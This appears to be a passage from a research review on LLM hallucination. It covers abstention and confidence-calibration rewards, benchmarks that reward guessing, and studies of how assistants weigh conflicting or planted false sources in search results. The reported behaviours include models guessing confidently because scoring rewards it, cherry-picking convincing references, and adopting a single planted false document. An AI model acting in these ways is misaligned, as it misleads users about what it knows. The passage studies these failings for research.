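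Each version trained on only 504 questions, which weakens this evidence against reinforcement learning. The automatic marking was also too strict. A reviewer found that it had wrongly counted 40 of 150 sampled responses as errors. With those corrected, the selector's score on NQ-Open was still slightly below zero.

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for abstaining reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

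None of this helps much when a model is confidently wrong. A model that is 80% confident in a popular myth will state it when L is 1 or 3 and decline to answer only when L is 9. A reward based on correct reference answers penalises myths given as answers to the training questions, but this reduces other myths only if the model can distinguish them from its other confident answers.

### Training a model to state its confidence

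If a model gives a confidence level with each answer, users can decide how much confidence they need instead of relying on one threshold for everybody. A confidence of 60% might be enough for someone settling a bet but not for a pharmacist.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to write an answer and then its confidence, with the reward

reward = correctness − (confidence − correctness)²

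where correctness is 1 or 0. The second term is the Brier penalty, which encourages accurate confidence. It might seem that a model could avoid the penalty by giving an answer it knows to be wrong, with 0% confidence. But that earns nothing. If the chance of being right is p and the model states it accurately, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p), or p². This comes to 0.25 for an answer with a 50% chance and 0.81 for one with a 90% chance, so the model does best by giving its most probable answer.

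Not every penalty for miscalibration has this property. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer with a 50% chance of being correct would score 0.5 − 0.693 = −0.193 on average, so the model would do better by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, whose answers require combining information from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so that the model would often lack the evidence it needed. They then tested it on held-out HotpotQA questions and on six other datasets.

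| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: calibration error | Other sets: accuracy | Other sets: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Adding the Brier penalty to the reward reduced accuracy almost not at all. After ordinary training, the model's stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. With the penalty, a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one about 69% of the time. The calibration error on unfamiliar questions was still large, at 0.21, so a user who relied on the model's stated confidence for such questions would often be misled.

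Training a model to state its confidence is closely related to training it to abstain. If a right answer scores 1 − t, a wrong one −t and an abstention 0, answering has a positive expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds the threshold t. If a model answers whenever its stated confidence exceeds t, its score averaged over every threshold from 0 to 1 is exactly half of Damani and colleagues' reward. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this kind of averaging to replace training on many separate thresholds with a single reward for stated confidence.

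The method also has an exploration problem like the one that affects abstention. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning trains a model only on the confidence values it already produces. If a model always writes 90% or 95%, an answer of 30% is never scored, even when it would have earned a higher reward.

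### Why most tests reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues, whose theorems explain why pretraining produces errors, argue that assistants still guess despite these methods because of the tests developers use to choose between models. Most tests count the share of right answers, so L, the penalty for a wrong answer, is zero, and abstaining never scores better than guessing.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten influential tests from four public leaderboards, including GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, rates replies to real users from 1 to 10. On that scale, "I don't know" might score 3 or 4 because it is unhelpful, while a fair reply with factual errors or hallucinations scores 5 or 6.

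Two OpenAI models show how misleading accuracy can be. Kalai and colleagues ran both on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini on the ordinary test only because GPT-5-mini declined to answer more often. When the question asked for a best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%.

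### Stating the scoring rule in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose that test designers should state in each question how they will score wrong answers and abstentions. A model can then guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and decline to answer when the penalty is large, as students do in exams.

The paper tested the proposal on four models that were at or near the frontier in February 2026, using a simple method to reduce hallucination. The model answers twice, judges whether its answers agree, and declines to answer if they don't. The table shows the results on SimpleQA. The last two columns give the average score when the question stated a scoring rule equivalent to L = 1.

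| Model | Right | Right, with check | Wrong | Wrong, with check | Score at L = 1 | Score at L = 1, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The check removed many more wrong answers than right ones, yet it lowered the accuracy of all four models. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the question included the scoring rule, the check improved every model's score at every penalty.

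Stating the rule alone also helped. Grok 4's ordinary answers would have scored 0.02 at L = 1, but it scored 0.22 when the question stated the rule. All four models were still overconfident. When L was 3 or 9, each would have scored higher by declining every question than it did without the check.

The result for L = 0 is less impressive than it sounds because Kalai and colleagues used a different procedure there. Declining is pointless when errors carry no penalty, so they had the model pick the better of its two answers. The check also can't detect a myth that the model repeats in both answers.

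Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be before it answers. A model could learn to follow such a rule perfectly and still guess when the user doesn't give one. Their experiment shows which models a new test would favour, but it doesn't test whether developers would respond by training more cautious models. They plausibly would, since companies compete on published scores.

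### Current scores on AA-Omniscience

At least one prominent test does penalise wrong answers. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a set of 6,000 difficult questions on business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. Models get no search tools, and the prompt tells them that declining is better than being wrong. The two main measures are

net score = 100 × (right − wrong) ÷ all questions

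hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partly right + declined)

When the test appeared, the best of 36 models had a net score of 4.8. Only three scored above zero, so a model that declined every question, and therefore scored zero, would have come fourth.

Scores have since risen a lot. In early December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a newer version without the questions that had become too easy, with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67. The difference between the two figures means that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. It failed to give a fully right answer to 21% of the questions, so its hallucination rate was roughly 12 ÷ 21, or 57%. Two Gemini 4 models, Carbon and Argon, had the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, at 8%.

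So a model can have the highest net score and still have a high hallucination rate, because the rate excludes questions the model answers correctly. The next table compares Claude Fable 5.2 with a hypothetical model that answers far fewer questions correctly and declines far more.

| For 100 questions | Claude Fable 5.2 | Invented cautious model |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 79 | 20 |
| Wrong | 12 | 3 |
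| Partly right or declined | 9 | 77 |
| Net score | 67 | 17 |
| Hallucination rate | 57% | 4% |
| Wrong as a share of right and wrong answers | 13% | 13% |
| Net score if errors cost 9 | −29 | −7 |

A definite answer from either model has the same 13% chance of being wrong. The hallucination rates differ so much because the cautious model could have erred on 80 questions and declined nearly all of them, while Claude Fable 5.2 could have erred on only 21. Those 21 probably include many on which it was confident and mistaken, which are the hardest to decline. A model that knows very little can get a low rate more easily. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a small model that knows no Māori and can say "I don't know" to a question in Māori, whereas a model that knows some has to judge how likely its answer is to be right.

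The best choice of model also depends on L, the harm done by a wrong answer relative to the benefit of a right one. The net score sets L at 1, which favours Claude Fable 5.2. If L were above about 6.6, the cautious model would do better, assuming that neither model changed its behaviour. If L were 9, it would be better to ask neither.

Models can also rank differently on measures of confidence. Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, tested 14 models on 3,000 questions about invented things, events after a model's training, very obscure facts and details missing from a supplied document. Models that declined to answer more often weren't reliably better calibrated when they did answer, though the relationship is uncertain with so few models.

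A low hallucination rate may matter more than a high net score for an assistant that can search. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models that have modest knowledge but refrain from guessing could suit such systems, because a model that detects that it lacks an answer can look it up.

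## Do trained assistants prefer reliable sources when documents disagree?

An assistant that doesn't know an answer can search for it, but the documents it finds may disagree. Assistants usually favour official and well-known sources when two claims differ only in their source. But this preference is weak, and repeating a claim can reverse the preference. In several tests, one false document among the search results made most of an assistant's answers wrong.

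To choose well between documents that disagree, a model must know which source is more reliable, act on that knowledge, and judge each claim on its evidence, regardless of who makes it. It can have one of these abilities without the others. Pretraining may already have taught it something about which sources to rely on, but in the cases covered here, the competing sources are in the prompt, usually named.

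### A ranking of invented sources

To isolate the effect of a source's name, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, used invented facts from invented sources. They tested 13 open instruction-tuned models as follows:

1. They made two tables about the same fictional person, building or event, differing in one detail, such as a person's nationality.
2. They asked the model which detail was correct and measured the probability of each answer.
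3. They attributed each table to a different source, such as a government agency and a social media user, and asked again.

source preference = p(answer A, with sources) − p(answer A, without sources)

They showed the tables in both orders, because models also tend to favour an answer for its position.

Every model favoured a claim with any named source over a claim without one. Across the models, government agencies ranked first and newspapers second, followed by private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both agencies and newspapers above individuals and social media users. The models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers, while a person's age, gender or academic title made little difference.

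Schuster and colleagues then asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible. In 139 of 195 comparisons, the model favoured the same source as when it had to choose between their claims, and favoured it more strongly. In 38, it significantly favoured one source when asked and the other when choosing between claims. The source an assistant rates as more credible is therefore not always the one it will follow.

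### When a weaker source repeats itself

The same experiment tested one government agency against social media users who agreed with each other. The table shows the average change in the models' preference compared with one agency against one user.

| Support for the social media claim | Change in preference (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Two users, each with a copy of the table | 33.9 |
| Two users, named above a single copy | 6.2 |
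| One user, with the table shown twice | 30.0 |

When the prompt contained two copies of the table, all the models switched to the social media claim, even if both copies came from the same user. But when two users shared one copy, the models kept the government's claim. The models responded to repeated text much more than to the number of people supporting the claim.

A sensible reader would do the opposite, because independent agreement from a second user adds evidence that a second copy of the same post doesn't. Web pages often contain text copied from other pages, so an assistant that counts copies as evidence is easy to mislead.

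Telling the models to assess credibility and ignore simple repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore their original ranking.

### The SMeL Test

Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025), in *The SMeL Test*, asked whether models can disregard a bad source when told to. They generated documents about fictional government agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of seven sources, from *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to fan fiction and unsigned conspiratorial rants. Each document had a matching web address or was labelled as unknown, and the prompt told the model to discard untrustworthy ones. There were three tasks:

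- The model sees one untrustworthy document that answers a question, and should decline to answer.
- The model sees a reliable and an unreliable document that disagree about a number, and should give the reliable one's figure.
- The model writes a summary from a reliable and an unreliable document, and should leave out anything found only in the unreliable one.

These are the error rates when the unreliable document imitated the message board 4chan and the reliable one imitated *Britannica*:

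| Model | Answered from 4chan alone | Failed to give *Britannica*'s figure | Used 4chan in a summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.5% | 18.3% | 45.7% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 10.3% | 19.7% |
| o4-mini | 95.8% | 1.3% | 23.7% |
| o3 | 99.2% | 1.3% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.3% | 2.7% | 6.7% |

Most models could choose the more reliable of two sources, but they almost never refused to use an unreliable source when it was the only one they had. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best at refusing, answered from fan fiction 71% of the time. Larger models in the same family were not reliably better, and Llama 3 70B arguably did worse than Llama 3 8B at resolving contradictions. Models that reason before answering (the last three in the table) did much better on contradictions. Reasoning helped less consistently with summaries, where o3 used the 4chan document twice as often as GPT-4o.

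A model can identify a source as unreliable and still use it. In one case, Gemini wrote in its reasoning that fan fiction is creative writing and not a factual source, but its summary then named a grant programme that only the fan fiction had mentioned.

Ahdritz and Kleiman also used 413 pairs of real news articles, one from Reuters and one from an unreliable site, and inserted a conflicting detail such as the colour of someone's shirt. Gemini failed to give the Reuters version 24% of the time. This includes the 22% of cases where it answered "I don't know", which counted as a failure. It gave the wrong detail in only about 2% of cases. Declining to answer seems defensible, since Reuters can also get such details wrong.

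The models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier. Later studies include newer models but use different tasks, so they can't show whether scores on these tests have improved.

### Misjudging a source, or failing to use the judgement

Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, measured separately whether models know which sources are reliable and whether they act on that knowledge. In their benchmark, Learn2Discern, the model first estimates the answer to a numerical question. It then sees a figure attributed to a real news outlet and gives a new estimate. The figure is the true answer multiplied by 1/3, 1/2, 1, 2 or 3. The benchmark uses 132 outlets, with reliability measured by combining professional ratings.

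The main measure is the rank correlation between an outlet's reliability and how far the model moves its estimate. A value of 1 means the model always moves its estimate further for more reliable outlets, and 0 means reliability makes no difference. Across 13 models, the correlations ranged from 0.02 to 0.06. The models responded about twice as much to an outlet's popularity as to its reliability, though both effects were tiny.

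To find out why, Ashkinaze and colleagues had the models rate each outlet before reconsidering their answers. Two correlations separate the possible failures:

- The models' ratings correlated with the professional ones at 0.41, so they had a moderately good idea of which outlets are reliable.
- The changes in their estimates correlated with their own ratings at 0.46, so they made only partial use of that idea.

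Both failures matter. Even with this prompt, the correlation between their changes and the professional ratings was only 0.09.

Larger and newer models were better at moving towards claims that improved their estimates, but no better at telling reliable outlets from unreliable ones. GPT-5 had the best score for improving its estimates (0.22) but a typical score for telling outlets apart (0.03). The low score may matter less than it seems to, because a model that knows the answer should ignore a false figure from any outlet, and GPT-5 kept 92% of its correct answers when the prompt contradicted them. The test also attributed false claims to reliable outlets as often as to unreliable ones, so following the reliable outlets wouldn't have made a model more accurate.

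### Reliability the model can see

Models use a source's reliability much better when the prompt includes its track record. Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, tested six models on a fictional village where two people forecast the river's level each week. The prompt listed twenty weeks of results, in which one forecaster was right 18 times and the other 10. The models then rated the likelihood of various claims from 0 to 100. The table shows how much higher they rated a claim when the better forecaster endorsed it than when the worse one did.

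| Model | New river forecasts | Natural causes of events | Spiritual causes of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8 | 24.5 | 0.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.8 | 22.7 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5 | 19.3 | 20.2 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29.2 | 30.3 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 41.1 | 18.2 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |

All six used the record to judge new forecasts. Five also used it to judge natural explanations, such as blaming a recurring fever on goat pens, but hardly at all to judge spiritual ones, such as blaming it on spirits from the burial ground. These five may have given the goat-pen explanation too much credit, because predicting a river's level is weak evidence that someone understands disease.

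Models rated spiritual claims between 0 and 7 when nobody endorsed them, so a record might have had little effect because the claims seemed absurd. Guan therefore repeated the test with the model playing a villager in a world where spirits exist. The gap remained in four of the five models and disappeared in Qwen.

The better forecaster's endorsement of natural causes counted for 5 to 18 points less when they credited their record to a river spirit instead of a measuring post, even though the record was identical.

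Another experiment attributed meaningless New Age statements to either a physicist or a spiritual leader. People in an earlier survey had found the physicist more credible, but the models favoured the spiritual leader in 10 of 12 set-ups. When equally meaningless statements used the vocabulary of physics, the models favoured the physicist in 10 of 12. They were matching speakers to vocabulary, which isn't evidence of whether a statement is true. In a third experiment, models answered as particular survey participants. After a trusted expert said that the mechanism behind a belief was "a mystery", the models' confidence fell by 1.0 to 1.6 points on a seven-point scale for scientific beliefs, but hardly at all for religious ones.

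These experiments used only two statements of each kind and eight pairs of explanations. The explanations also had no correct answer, so the village test measures how far a model extends trust, not whether it does so accurately.

### One false document among the search results

Research assistants that run their own searches have to judge claims on evidence, because the answer may be scattered across several documents. *DRNOISE* (2026) tests this with 100 questions. One asks which supplier had a current safety certificate on 31 March 2024 and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. No single record states the answer, but certificate records and delivery logs together identify Brindle Components, and accounts and gate records independently identify the same company. In the second version of the test, the searchable collection also contains a short trade-publication review that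 names another company, Orison Fabrication.

| Model | Correct without the false document | Correct with it | Previously correct answers replaced by the false one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |

The models were able to work out the answers, since they usually did so when the false document was absent. When it was present, they searched less and often accepted its claim even after retrieving records that contradicted it. Prompting them to verify claims helped but didn't fully restore their accuracy. With different search software, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by 48 points instead of 66, so the size of the drop depends partly on the system around the model.

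Earlier models failed similarly. In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) built four small artificial internets and put one false article at the top of the first search results. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, though it used the search tools about as often as before, and the models' stated confidence stayed high. The accuracy of people using the same search tool fell only from 98% to 93%, but the sample was small and meant to check that the questions had findable answers. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) found that with a single misleading document, research agents adopted a false conclusion 54.7% of the time on average, up from zero.

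### Training models to weigh sources

The first well-known attempt at such training was WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI taught to search the web and quote what it found. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, describe the procedure:

1. The model learned from about 6,000 demonstrations of people searching, quoting pages and writing answers.
2. Contractors compared about 21,500 pairs of answers with references. The instructions asked them to rate how trustworthy the references were and whether each claim had support from a reliable source or was common knowledge.
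3. A reward model learned to predict which answer they preferred overall.
4. The largest model wrote 64 answers to each question, and the system kept the one with the highest reward.

On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about misconceptions, 75% of WebGPT's answers were true and 54% were both true and informative, well above GPT-3's results. Nakano and colleagues credit a preference for reliable sources, which they attribute to the search engine's filtering and their own instructions. They did not separate that effect from the benefit of being able to search. The ratings of trustworthiness did not enter the training directly, because the reward model used only the overall preference. WebGPT still sometimes quoted very unreliable pages, and once answered that you can make a wish come true "by the power of thought".

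They also warn that this reward encourages a model to cherry-pick references that raters will find convincing. A rater who sees only the quotations can't tell whether the model left out a better source that disagreed.

*Not All Contexts Are Equal* (2024) fine-tunes models on about 15,000 examples whose documents carry credibility labels, after finding that even ChatGPT responded little to such labels in a prompt. But the labels partly reflect how well a document matches the question, and a page can match perfectly and still be wrong. At best, the training teaches a model to use credibility labels that someone else must assign correctly.

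Recent training for search assistants mostly rewards things other than preferring reliable sources. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) points out that the usual rewards, for a correct final answer or good retrieval, don't explicitly assess whether sources are independent or how a model resolves conflicts between them. *SOAR* (2026) adds a reward for matching the source that the model cites. *ATTRICITE* (2026) rewards finding the paper that a scientific author cited. Both could make an assistant's sources easier to check, but a model could faithfully cite an unreliable source and still earn the reward.

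Rewarding correct answers may indirectly teach a model which sources to prefer, but it may also teach the model to trust a source's name too much. *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (2026) swapped the source labels on 1,584 claims to see whether a fact-checking model changed its verdict. Standard reinforcement learning made an 8-billion-parameter model rely more on the labels, although the reward was not explicitly based on them. If reputable sources are usually right in the training data, relying on their names is an easy way to earn reward, but it fails when a reputable source is wrong.

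The clearest measured success is narrower. Schuster and colleagues trained the small model Gemma 3 4B to give the same answer whether or not the prompt repeated a table. As in self-distillation, the loss penalised departures from a frozen copy of the original model, in this case from its answers to the prompt without repetition:

loss = 0.2 × (divergence on the original prompt) + 0.8 × (divergence on the prompt with repetition)

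The training used only newspapers and private individuals as sources. With an added prompt about credibility, it still cut the effect of repetition by 78% when a government agency contradicted a social media user, and by 79% when the agency contradicted a claim with no source. In the second case, the model kept about 73% of its original preference for the agency. The method makes a model's ranking of sources more consistent, but it doesn't correct a bad ranking.

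None of these studies shows that a training method makes a model choose the more accurate of two conflicting sources more often. Showing this would require comparing the same model before and after training, on disputes where the correct answer is established and the better-known source is sometimes wrong.

Developers can also screen documents for reliability before the model reads them. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) multiplies each document's relevance by a reliability score for its type of source. A page with relevance 0.8 and reliability 0.5 scores 0.40, so it ranks below a page with relevance 0.6 and reliability 0.9, which scores 0.54. This keeps some bad pages away from the model, provided that their source type marks them as unreliable. Asking the model to judge reliability itself has had less effect on accuracy. In *ConflictScore* (2026), having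 a model assess the retrieved documents before answering raised its TruthfulQA score only from 85.03 to 85.19.

### Is a preference for official sources just deference?

A model that sides with governments and famous newspapers may have learned deference rather than accuracy. Tests on invented facts can't distinguish the two. A fictional agency's budget has no true value, so a model scores well on the SMeL Test's contradictions by repeating whatever *Britannica* supposedly says. Schuster and colleagues deliberately avoid recommending their models' ranking of sources. They consider trust in institutions generally good, but note that special interests can capture an institution and that marginalised people are sometimes more credible about their own circumstances. Reliability ratings have a similar weakness. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) treats one widely used set of outlet ratings as a contested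 professional standard rather than the truth about any outlet.

In the supplier question, the gate log is less prestigious than the trade publication, but it is right because it records when the lorries arrived. A model that ranked the two by prestige would name the wrong company.

Deference can also lead a model to reject true reports. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026) found that models often treat celebrity stories as suspicious because no public institution confirms them. GPT-5.2 labelled a genuine report about legal filings involving the Kardashian family as fake, both before and after the researchers rewrote it in the style of hard news. In a small trial, four prompts meant to reduce such mistakes corrected at most three of 33 and introduced more errors than they fixed.

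A source's reputation is still useful evidence when there is little else to go on. It should set the starting estimate, but strong evidence should be able to overturn it. Suppose a ministry's statements are right nine times in ten, and an anonymous post contradicts one of them. If the post offers no evidence, it is reasonable to believe the ministry. But if the post includes a delivery record that would be 30 times as likely to exist if the ministry were wrong, the odds in the ministry's favour fall from 9:1 to 9:30, which gives it a 23% chance of being right.

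Training could reward a model for preferring reliable sources by using questions with known answers, where official statements are usually right but sometimes conflict with records the model can find. If the direct summary were always false, as it is in *DRNOISE*, a model could learn to reject every direct summary without checking any records. The training set would therefore need some correct summaries and some incorrect records.
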